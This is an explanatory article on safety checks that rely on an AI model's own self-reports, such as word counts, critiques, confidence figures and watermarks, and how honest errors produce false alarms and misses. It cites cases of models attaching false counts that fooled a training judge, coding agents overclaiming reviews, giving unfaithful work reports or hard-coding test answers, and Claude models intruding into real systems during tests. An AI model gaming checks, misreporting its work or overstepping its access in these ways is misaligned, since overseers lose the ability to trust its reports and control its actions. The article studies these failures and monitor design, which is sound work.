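# Safety checks that rely on the competence of the AI model being checked

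## What kind of safety check depends on the model it checks?

Developers and operators use safety checks to find out whether an AI language model is behaving as they intended. Some of these checks rely partly on evidence from the model itself. The operator asks the model to count something in its own text, criticise its own answer, say how sure it is, or state whether it broke a rule, and treats the reply as a sign of whether something has gone wrong. These checks assume that the model can do what the operator asks. If it can't, the check can give a wrong result even when the model behaved as intended.

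Suppose an operator tells a model to write twenty sentences and put the word count after each one. A short program then counts the words and raises an alarm if any of its counts differs from the model's. The operator uses the counts to test whether the model follows an exact instruction and reports truthfully on the result. They can also expose tampering, because if somebody later adds a word to a sentence, its count will no longer match.

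*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained on a prompt that asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even though the true counts differed. A second model judged the replies during training, and the labels helped to fool it because it was poor at counting.

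Four terms cover the parts of such a check. The *checked model* is the model whose output or conduct the check is meant to police. A *self-report* is any statement the checked model makes about its own output, knowledge or conduct, such as the twenty numbers in the example. The *verifier* is the program, person or second model that reads the self-report and decides whether to raise an alarm. The *threshold* is the score or number of mismatches that triggers the alarm. In the example it is one mismatch, but an operator willing to tolerate a few could set it at four.

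What the operator wants to catch is a violation, such as a knowingly false report or a forbidden passage in the text. A *false alarm* is an alarm when no violation occurred, and a *miss* is a violation that raises no alarm. A model that miscounts its fourteenth sentence in good faith sets off a false alarm. If it counts every sentence correctly but puts forbidden instructions into the fourteenth, the result is a miss. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, a paper on automated checks of AI agents' work, write the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

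- α = P(pass | defective), the rate of misses;
- β = P(reject | conforming), the rate of false alarms.

They want both α and β published, since a verifier that rejects everything has α = 0 and one that accepts everything has β = 0. Neither figure includes the *base rate*, the share of all checked outputs that are violations, which helps determine what share of the alarms are real.

### How a model writes, and what it can know about what it wrote

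A language model can miscount words because it does not receive text as words. Software called a tokenizer first converts the text into tokens, which are chunks with numeric IDs. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "cryptocurrency", which splits into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency", and puts the usual vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The number of tokens in a word also varies by model. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine.

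The model then writes its reply one token at a time, computing what is likely to come next from all the text so far. It has no separate word counter, so any count it gives before writing a sentence is a prediction, and any count it gives afterward is an estimate based on the existing text.

The evidence suggests that tokenization does not explain all miscounting. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately seven open-weight models counted the items in a bracketed list. Lists of random strings used about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words, yet all seven models counted the random strings more accurately. *CharBench* (2025) likewise found only a weak link between tokenization and errors in counting characters within words. Word length and the size of the count mattered more.

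Because a model writes token by token, its later explanation of how it reached an answer is also newly generated text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that this text describes the earlier computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, compares the explanation with the computation in one small case, where Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the network approximates the sum while another works out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude for its method, it described the one taught in school, carrying the 1.

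Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, suggests that models make such errors because ordinary training never shows them their own internal states, so they get no practice in reporting them. Barak and colleagues point out that a model reporting on its own reply can still draw on its earlier internal processing through attention, the mechanism that links each position in a text to the ones before it, though they do not know how much this helps. Geiping also trained models to report some of their internal states correctly, so these errors may reflect a lack of training more than a fixed limit.

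### Four kinds of self-report

Word counts are one example of **computed facts and marks**. Another is the self-fingerprint, which is either a value the model computes from its own output or a pattern it builds into that output, such as sentences whose first letters spell an agreed word. These require exact bookkeeping, often while the model is composing something else. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write a total of 1,000 summaries, then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length. The errors were larger for longer texts.

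A **critique** requires the model to find a fault in its answer and state it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained the same models on answering, judging whether an answer has a flaw, and stating the flaw as separate tasks. Even the larger models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, so a critique that finds no fault is weak evidence that the answer is sound. A model that readily checks its work may still check it badly. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten AI agents working at a command line tried to verify their finished work more than 99% of the time, but many wrong solutions remained.

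A **confidence figure** is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The verifier might send every answer below 80% to a person. This check depends on how well the model predicts its own success, which is a separate skill from answering correctly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, meaning that another model's stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. On hard problems, stated confidence can be far from the actual success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its mean estimate was 0.617, and its success rate was 0.103.

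**Accounts of conduct** cover what the model did and whether it broke a rule. To give an accurate account, the model must work out what happened from a long record, understand the rule, and recognise that its conduct broke it. Barak and colleagues report that models fail to confess honestly more often when the original lapse came from confusion than when it was intentional. This is to be expected, since a model that misunderstood an instruction will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews its compliance. Models also seem to be weak at describing themselves more generally. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports that models predicted their own behaviour equally well whether the question was about themselves or about "capable AI agents in general". Asking in the first person mainly made the answers more flattering.

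### Unable or dishonest

When a self-report turns out to be false, the operator wants to know whether the model lied or made a mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two by comparing three things: the truth T, the model's belief B, and its statement S. A model is inaccurate when B differs from T. It lies when S differs from B and it intends the receiver to accept S. Take a sentence that has 11 words where the instruction demanded 12:

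| | Able (B = T) | Unable (B ≠ T) |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest (S = B)** | Believes 11, reports 11. No alarm. | Believes 12, reports 12. Alarm. |
| **Dishonest (S ≠ B)** | Believes 11, reports 12. Alarm. | Believes 13, reports 12. Alarm. (Believes 12, reports 11: no alarm, by luck.) |

The verifier sees S and T but never B. A mismatch between S and T shows only that the model was not both honest and able, so three of the four cells remain possible. The honest miscount and the deliberate lie both give the figure 12. A match is more informative but not conclusive, because a dishonest model with a false belief can give the right number by accident. Changing the threshold does not help. To tell the cells apart, the operator needs evidence about B, or at least about how often the model errs when it has no reason to deceive.

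Ren and colleagues obtain S with a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, then infer B by asking for the same fact three times in neutral terms. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Their method suits facts about the world, on which a model tends to give stable answers. It is less clear what a model "believes" about the length of a sentence it has just written.

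The list-counting experiments make it harder to tell dishonesty from inability. When the models tested by Ait Hou and colleagues gave a wrong count, a simple statistical readout of their internal activity still recovered the right one in 85 to 96% of cases, against about 7% for a control. If that internal value is the model's belief (B), then its statement (S) differs from B and a slip counts as dishonest, unless the definition also requires intent, which no verifier observes. If belief is instead whatever the model answers to a neutral question, the slip is an ordinary false belief. The second reading seems more useful for a safety check, but "unable" then has to cover a model that represents the right number internally and fails to output it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, calling honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers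 cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

A model's ability can also vary with the wording of the instruction. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), the same model, given the same item and target, met an exact word count when the instruction was worded positively but missed it under another wording.

The chef's letter fits none of the cells well. Before writing it, the model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate, but it then attached exact labels. It could not count reliably and had no good grounds for the figures it gave. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a similar category, the *negligent falsehood*, as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have understood that.

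### What the verifier can establish alone

A word count is a *recomputable report*, meaning the verifier can establish exactly whether it is true without the model. This lets the verifier avoid a flaw that Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation, in which the party being judged controls the value that decides the verdict. There will always be some subject that passes such a check without having the property it tests for. Their rule is "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". The twenty-sentence check follows this rule in substance, because the program counts the words itself and uses the model's figures only for comparison. A verifier that accepted the model's "(12)" as the count would break the rule.

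An agent's account of what it did can be checked against logs, but only as far as the logs record its actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files, then used the transcripts to check whether at least one distinctive line of each file had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, at least one file failed this test. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The study didn't measure intent, so it shows that these accounts were misleading but not why.

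Logs do not always show whether a claim is true, however. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 work reports, counting both claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond what the records support. In a separate collection of 395 claims that users had disputed, 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not show what had happened. A verifier therefore needs a third verdict, besides true and false, for claims it cannot settle. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, grades claims as proven, unproven or failed.

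When a model critiques an answer, a verifier can often test a fault that the model points out, but to confirm that the answer has no faults, it must do the whole search itself. A verifier cannot check a single confidence figure by recomputing it, because "70%" is compatible with both a right answer and a wrong one. Only a long run of answers with known outcomes can discredit it. Whether someone can check a model's reports about its inner workings depends largely on their access to the computation. Geiping uses questions such as which of a network's specialised sub-networks ranked highest for a given word, which a developer with full access can look up but a customer who sees only the text cannot.

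Other checks need no self-report. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems with some of the tests, and held back up to ten tests per problem. An agent that just copies the expected answers into its program will pass the visible tests and probably fail the hidden ones, whatever it says about its work. But an honest attempt that contains a mistake can fail them too. On 145 well-posed problems, six solutions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one: two were legitimate attempts with a flaw, one had hard-coded answers, and three used shortcuts that do not solve the problem in general. Three more shortcut solutions passed every test. The result of a hidden test therefore still depends on how well the model does the task. A self-report check also depends on how well the model can describe what it did,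 which it can do poorly even when it does the task well.

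## How does a less capable model set off false alarms?

In the twenty-sentence check, one wrong count raises the alarm, so an honest model has to get all twenty right. Its *reporting accuracy*, p, is the share of its self-reports that are correct when it is trying to report truthfully. Assume that every count has the same chance p of being right and that an error in one count doesn't affect the others. The chance that all n counts are right is then p multiplied by itself n times, and the false-alarm rate is

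β = 1 − pⁿ.

A model that counts 98% of sentences correctly has a 0.98²⁰ = 0.668 probability of counting all twenty sentences in a reply correctly, so it sets off a false alarm on 33% of its honest replies of that length. The false alarm rate is 88% at 90% accuracy and 2% at 99.9%.

When errors are rare, β is roughly n(1 − p), the number of items times the error rate, so doubling the number of sentences roughly doubles the false alarm rate. To keep that rate to 1% over twenty counts, p has to be at least 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.9995, which is one mistake in 2,000 counts.

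*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can finish without a mistake. The length is H = ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up, where p is the model's accuracy on each item and s is the success rate the user wants. With s at one half, H is the number of items at which an honest model becomes more likely to fail the check than to pass it, which is 7 items at 90% accuracy, 35 at 98% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 98% to 99.9%, a gain that looks small on a benchmark, therefore lets the operator ask for about twenty times as many items.

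Monitors that score a text as the model writes it have the same problem. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if a safe text's score falls below the threshold at any step, so each additional step is another chance for a false alarm.

### What share of the alarms are real

To find the share of real alarms, the operator has to combine β, which covers honest replies only, with the base rate. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 contains a violation and that the check catches 95% of violations. Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given a violation into the chance of a violation given an alarm, gives

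P(violation | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + β × 0.999).

Out of 100,000 replies, 100 contain a violation, and 95 of those raise an alarm. The other 99,900 are honest, but a fraction β of them also raise an alarm.

| Reporting accuracy p | β for 20 counts | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 87.8% | 95 | 87,754 | 0.1% |
| 0.98 | 33.2% | 95 | 33,206 | 0.3% |
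| 0.999 | 2.0% | 95 | 1,979 | 4.6% |

If the model counts with 98% accuracy, a reviewer has to open about 350 alarms to find one violation. At 99.9% accuracy, the reviewer has to open about 22. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate β would have to fall to 0.095%, which means the model could make only one mistake in about 21,000 counts.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that looks for intruders in computer networks. Erbacher (2022) recalls in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that data mining was the fashionable method at the time and that none of these detectors proved viable, because their false-alarm rates stayed too high.

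*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor AI agents, applies the argument to language models. It assumes that 8% of cases are malicious and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of the malicious cases and 90% of the benign ones, so only 44% of its flags are real. The 8% is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper uses as the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. The choice of base rate matters a great deal, since raising it from 0.1% to 8% would increase the share of real alarms from the word-count check at 99.9% accuracy from 4.6% to 81%.

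False alarms are also common among monitors that don't rely on counting. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from safety monitors that read the records of AI agents. Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were raised on safe runs. The datasets were benchmarks, and monitors with the same error rates would produce a higher share of false alarms where violations are rarer. The monitors also gave false and genuine alarms similar scores, so changing the threshold would not have separated them.

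### When the same mistake causes a miss

A wrong word count causes a false alarm because the verifier raises an alarm whenever it doesn't get a correct report. Other checks treat a signal as evidence of a violation, so they miss the violation if the model fails to produce the signal.

When a model makes a mistake in a self-fingerprint, the result can be a false alarm or a miss, depending on how the fingerprint is used. Suppose a company has its model write twenty-sentence texts in which the first letters of the sentences spell an agreed phrase. If the company treats any text without the phrase as altered, a slip by the model sets off a false alarm. If a school looks for the same phrase to find out which essays the model wrote, a slip lets an essay pass as a student's own work. In both cases the chance of a slip is 1 − pⁿ, or 33% at 98% accuracy per sentence. It counts towards the false alarm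 rate, β, in the company's check and the miss rate, α, in the school's.

A less capable model can set off a false alarm by inventing a problem, either when it confesses to a violation it didn't commit or when it reports a fault in a sound answer. Critiques and admissions of rule-breaking usually count as evidence only when the model produces them, so a model that misses a real fault in its answer raises no alarm.

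False alarms are easier to notice than missed violations. If a model fails to produce a correct count sheet for a third of its honest replies, the operator in the example above gets about 33,000 false alarms. If the model instead fails to recognise a third of its violations, the operator misses 33 of the 100 and gets no alarm for them. A check that raises few alarms may therefore have just as large a *capability gap* as one that raises many. The capability gap is the amount by which the model's competence falls short of what the check assumes.

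Designers still have a good reason to prefer an alarm that goes off when an expected signal is missing, because anyone with something to hide can't avoid it by staying silent. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this kind of alarm to check AI agreements between rival states. Devices in a data centre send the other side hashes, which are short codes computed from the network traffic. If a cheater shuts the devices down, the hashes stop arriving, so it would also have to forge plausible ones to escape detection. This suits hardware that computes a hash exactly and almost never gets it wrong. A language model that counts words has a much higher error rate, and every error sets off the same alarm as a device that has gone silent.

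### Errors come in bunches

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and neither is true of language models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats pⁿ only as a baseline, because dependence between steps can make the real chance of a perfect run much higher or lower.

Some of the dependence arises within a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of those answering without intermediate reasoning had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The researchers then edited the conversation history to control the share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn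 100. They were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline. Models that reason before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

A strict check raises the alarm at the first error, so later errors don't affect the result. They do distort the estimate of p. An average over all counts includes those that went wrong after an earlier error, so it understates the model's accuracy before its first error, and the formula then predicts too many false alarms. Runs of errors matter more when the verifier accepts a few mismatches, because a single run can use up all the mismatches allowed.

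Errors can occur in a row without one causing the next. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They point out that a hard task may cause both the first failure and the next.

Difficulty also varies with the length and language of a text. In *TASE* (2025), a test of how well models handle the units of a text, counting accuracy was above 60% for sentences under ten words and below 20% for those over 75. The clearest evidence on language comes from confidence figures. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that give a probability for each option in a fixed list. For each model, they found the confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers in English were correct, then used the same threshold in 13 other languages. In Tamil, 10% of the accepted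 answers were wrong, twice the share in English. The threshold also held back 20% of answers in Tamil, compared with 15% in English, so Tamil speakers got more alarms as well as more misses.

It is hard to predict which users will be affected most. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, pooled questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and sent the half that a small model was least confident about to a larger model. Across nine combinations of model family and dataset, the referral rates of the most and least referred languages differed by 3 to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest rate in five combinations, Bangla in three and Urdu in one.

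An example with invented figures shows how an average hides this. A model writes 1,000 honest replies, each with twenty counts. 900 of the replies are in English, where its reporting accuracy is 0.999, and 100 are in Tamil, where its accuracy is 0.90.

| | Honest replies | Accuracy per count | False alarms | Chance of a false alarm per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 0.999 | 18 | 2% |
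| Tamil | 100 | 0.90 | 88 | 88% |
| Actual total | 1,000 | 0.989 on average | 106 | 11% |
| Formula applied to the average | 1,000 | 0.989 | 197 | 20% |

The average overstates the total number of false alarms, because a reply with five wrong counts raises only one alarm. It also doesn't show that a tenth of the replies produce 83% of the false alarms. An operator who saw only the overall rate of 11% might find it tolerable, even though the check would be nearly useless to a Tamil speaker.

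The remedy seems to be measuring p separately for each language and type of text, but the choice of test material can distort the measurement. Du and colleagues gave their models the same reading-comprehension questions in two Tamil versions, one translated by people and one by a language model. Accuracy was 15.3 points below English on the human translation but only 6.2 points below on the machine translation. An operator who translates an English test set by machine will probably overestimate how well the model handles what Tamil speakers actually write.

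### What one mismatch can tell an investigator

Suppose the program counts 12 words in a sentence and the model has written "(11)". How much this mismatch should raise suspicion depends on the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation. With a catch rate of 95%, the factor is 48 at a reporting accuracy of 0.999, 2.9 at 0.98 and 1.08 at 0.90. At 0.90, the alarm carries almost no information because the model's honest errors alone would set it off on 88% of replies, whether or not they contained a violation.

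Further mismatches in the same reply are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they appear. If one error tends to lead to others, five wrong counts may all stem from one slip, and an investigator who treats them as five separate signs will be far too confident.

Besides a lie or an honest miscount, a mismatch can have causes outside the model. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling the causes apart the attribution problem. A hash may fail to match because someone tried to cheat, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the verifier's own software made an error. The verifier's software can also cause a mismatch in word counts, since it may count "well-known" as one word where the model counts two.

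Sometimes the model did not write the report. Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of failed agent runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one hand-designed system, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled these runs had mostly blamed one of the other agents. A model may also work from corrupted material. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment in the model, and warns that operators may retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory.

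An investigator can trace an error more easily with the full record than with only the mismatch. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Such evidence can show where an error entered, though it may not show why.

Without it, the investigator has to assume by default that an anomaly is either a malfunction or a deliberate breach. Cankaya expects an agreement between states to collapse under false positives if the verifier treats every technical fault as deliberate. But if a cheater knows that the verifier will blame anomalies on malfunction, the check loses much of its power to deter. He proposes that the two sides test the system beforehand to learn its usual false positives, and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.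 He does not specify those steps.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects reports of AI systems apparently pursuing hidden aims. Its classifier treats uncertain cases as ordinary mistakes. The paper predicts that this explanation will become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models improve. This agrees with the arithmetic above, because an alarm is stronger evidence of a hidden aim when honest errors are rarer.

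A model's own account of an incident can also mislead investigators. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company blamed faulty operations more than the models' alignment. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of such incidents, that diagnosis rested partly on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic published a new assessment, which also covered a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It concluded that the reasoning behind those statements had been biased toward the belief that the models were in a simulation. Anthropic had known throughout which models carried out the intrusions, and only its explanation changed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published between the two reports, Anthropic blamed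 both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, one of which was motivated reasoning.

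## Can a model measure or mark its own text?

The examples so far assumed that a model reports correctly between 90% and 99.9% of the time. Measured accuracy at counting is often far lower, and depends on the model, the length of the text and the wording of the request. Success rates for marks that a model works into its text, such as an acrostic, range from almost zero to 100%.

### Counting letters and words

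Letters are hard for a model to count because a token's ID doesn't reveal its spelling. To count the p's in "apple", the model must have learned the token's spelling from its training data. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave small open models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models scored close to the 33% that guessing would give. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word.

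The models did hold information about the letters, which the researchers recovered from the models' internal activity with a simple classifier. They traced the failure to a few components in the last layers that lowered the probability of the right answer. Models with 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern as those with 2 billion. Ait Hou and colleagues found a similar result for lists, where models also represented the right count but gave a wrong one. The letter-counting models had to answer in a single step, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model does when it can spell the word out first.

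Models count words less accurately as sentences get longer. *TASE* measured accuracy of just over 60% even on the shortest sentences, which is too low for a check that requires twenty correct sentence counts to work for most of the models it tested. At 60% per sentence, only about one honest reply in 27,000 would have all twenty counts right. Models also got worse at writing to a set length as that length increased, from over 60% success below ten words to under 10% above 75.

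OpenAI's o3 was the exception, scoring between 80% and 100% at every length up to about 250 words. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before they answer, as o3 does, but they did much worse. Averaged over both length tasks in English, Chinese and Korean, o3 scored 93.7%, DeepSeek-R1 52.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, while people scored 98.2%. A model that got 93.7% of its counts right would still set off a false alarm on 73% of its honest twenty-sentence replies, though sentences of ordinary length are easier than that average suggests.

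Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B estimated the length of its summaries much more accurately in words than in tokens, which suggests that working in tokens isn't the only reason models miscount words. They also found that the better a Qwen model was at estimating length, the better it was at writing to a set length. Tests of writing to a set length are therefore a rough guide to how well a model counts, which is useful because the figures for newer models come from such tests.

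In October 2026, *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* reported how often models could answer a question in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, succeeded 49.5% of the time when told to use "exactly N words". When they failed, they were off by about 1.4 words on average. They succeeded 28.9% of the time when told to avoid any number of words other than N. Moving the number to the end of a positive instruction also cut success, from 54.9% to 36.7% across nine models. The researchers had switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, and o3's results suggest that reasoning can make a large difference, so these figures may understate what the newest models can do when they can reason first.

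A model can track the length of its text by writing the count into it. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) told models to print a number before each word, counting down from the target length. The model then only has to subtract one from the last number it printed, instead of keeping a running total. On passages of 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 94.2% of the time, up from 1.9% with a plain instruction. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.6% to 72.1%.

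In a separate test on varied tasks, the countdown lowered a judge model's score for GPT-4.1's answers from 4.84 to 4.06, although writing a free draft first raised it to 5.33. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused the countdown or stopped after the first few numbers, and its average error grew twelvefold. Xie and Lee suspect that o4-mini treated the countdown as a request to disclose its hidden reasoning. A strict check would raise the same alarm for such a refusal as for a lie.

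### When the request itself causes the wrong count

Some wrong counts come from an unclear question. Xie and Lee also had eleven models count the words in short sentences, and average accuracy fell below 20% at ten words, much lower than one would expect from *TASE*. But they asked the models how many "tokens" were in the sentence, and a model that took this literally could have given an honest count of tokens instead of words. An operator who wants a word count has to define "word", and the verifier has to use the same definition.

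The wording of a prompt can also influence a model's answer. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) had models find and count the errors in 123 passages. When the prompt stated a number that was too high, GPT and Claude models repeated it exactly in 93% to 100% of their outputs, while Gemini models never did. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-5.4 overcounted by 7.3 errors on average, so it was poor at the task and had little basis for rejecting a number given in the prompt.

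This is relevant to the twenty-sentence check, although the task was different. An instruction to write a 12-word sentence and then state its length tells the model that 12 is the only answer that looks compliant. A model that can't count well may repeat that number, as the OpenAI model did with the chef's letter. The operator would learn more by asking for the count in a separate request that doesn't mention the target.

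### Why a hash is harder than a count

A verifier can accept a word count that is off by one or two, but a cryptographic hash has to be exactly right. A function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 256 bits, and changing one letter of the text changes about half of them. It splits the text into blocks of 64 bytes and puts each block through 64 rounds of additions, bit shifts and logical operations. Each round works on the result of the one before, so an early error corrupts the later rounds. The final string then matches the right one in about half its bits, as a random guess would, so the verifier can't tell whether the model made one slip or made up the whole string.

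Suppose a model tried to work out the hash of a 300-word text by hand. The text has about 1,800 characters and fills 29 blocks, which takes 1,856 rounds. If the model had a 99.9% chance of getting each round right, it would reach the correct hash 16% of the time, because the probabilities multiply as they do in a strict word-count check. At 99.99%, it would succeed 83% of the time. It would also need to know every character exactly, including spaces and punctuation, and it couldn't begin until the text was finished. Putting the hash inside the text it covers would also change that text.

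A language model hashing its own output is a hypothetical case. In Cankaya's proposal for verifying agreements between states, hardware computes the hashes, and a developer who wants a hash of a model's text can compute it with ordinary software. The case is still a useful extreme because a model has practically no chance of guessing the right hash. A lie would almost never pass, but most honest attempts would also fail until the model could carry out thousands of steps without an error.

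### Marks that allow for mistakes

Marks can tolerate more error than counts or hashes. An *in-context watermark* is a pattern that a model adds to its answer by following instructions in the prompt. For example, the model might favour words that begin with certain letters, or make the first letters of its sentences spell a string. The pattern is a kind of self-fingerprint, and the verifier needs only the finished text and the secret pattern to test for it.

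The test is statistical. The verifier looks at n units of the text, such as words, and counts the number X that fit the pattern. If the writer knew nothing about the pattern, each unit would fit it with some probability p0, so X would be about n·p0. The z-statistic measures how far X lies above that figure, in standard deviations:

z = (X − n·p0) / √(n·p0(1 − p0)).

If a chosen set of letters begins half of all words, then p0 = 0.5, and an unmarked 200-word answer would have about 100 words that begin with those letters. An answer with 130 such words has z = (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.2, a score that an unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 times if its words were independent. A verifier that accepts mistaking 1% of unmarked texts for marked ones can set the threshold at z = 2.33, or 117 words. The model can then go against the instruction in up to 83 of its 200 words and still pass.

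Longer text also makes the mark easier to detect, which is the opposite of its effect on a strict check. If 65% of a model's words fit the pattern, z is 2.1 after 50 words, 4.2 after 200 and 6.0 after 400.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tried four watermarks on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger o3-mini. They compared 500 marked texts with 500 human ones for each and set the threshold so that 1% of the human texts would pass as marked. The share of marked texts that they detected was:

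| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Put an invisible character after every word | 100% | 100% |
| Favour words with certain initials | 0.6% | 99.0% |
| Favour words from a list | 32.0% | 93.0% |
| Spell a string with the first letters of sentences | 3.6% | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini largely ignored the instructions about initials and acrostics. It reliably followed only the instruction about invisible characters, which produce the most fragile mark because paraphrasing removes them. A mark made by favouring words with certain initials survives paraphrasing, but anyone who knows the method can work out the letters from marked text and forge the mark.

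Liu and colleagues conclude that in-context watermarks depend heavily on a model's capability and will work better as models advance. They base this on a comparison of two models that differ in more than one respect. One of them, o3-mini, reasons before it answers and so has a chance to plan an acrostic. The gap between the two models may therefore come more from planning than from general capability.

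### Fourteen models and three marks

Four of the same researchers took part in a wider test in August 2026. For their benchmark, ICWBench, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models the same 500 open-ended questions with three kinds of instruction (*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

- **Token set:** the prompt lists a random fifth of the English tokens in a vocabulary and asks the model to use as many of them as it can. For the Qwen3 vocabulary, the list has about 17,700 entries.
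- **Initials:** the prompt gives 13 letters to favour at the start of words and 13 to avoid.
- **Acrostic:** the first letters of the sentences should spell an 18-letter string. The model may drop a letter after three failed attempts, and the verifier gives credit for letters that appear in the right order even if other sentences come between them.

Each model also answered the questions without the instruction. The researchers measured the share of marked answers they could detect at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unmarked ones. The table gives the results for seven of the models, and for two of them again after the training described below.

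| Model | Token set | Initials | Acrostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 54.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.0% | 0.4% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained | 92.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 94.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

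None of the 14 models could follow the token-set instruction. The AUC is the probability that a marked answer scores higher than an unmarked one. The best model reached 0.658, and chance would give 0.5.

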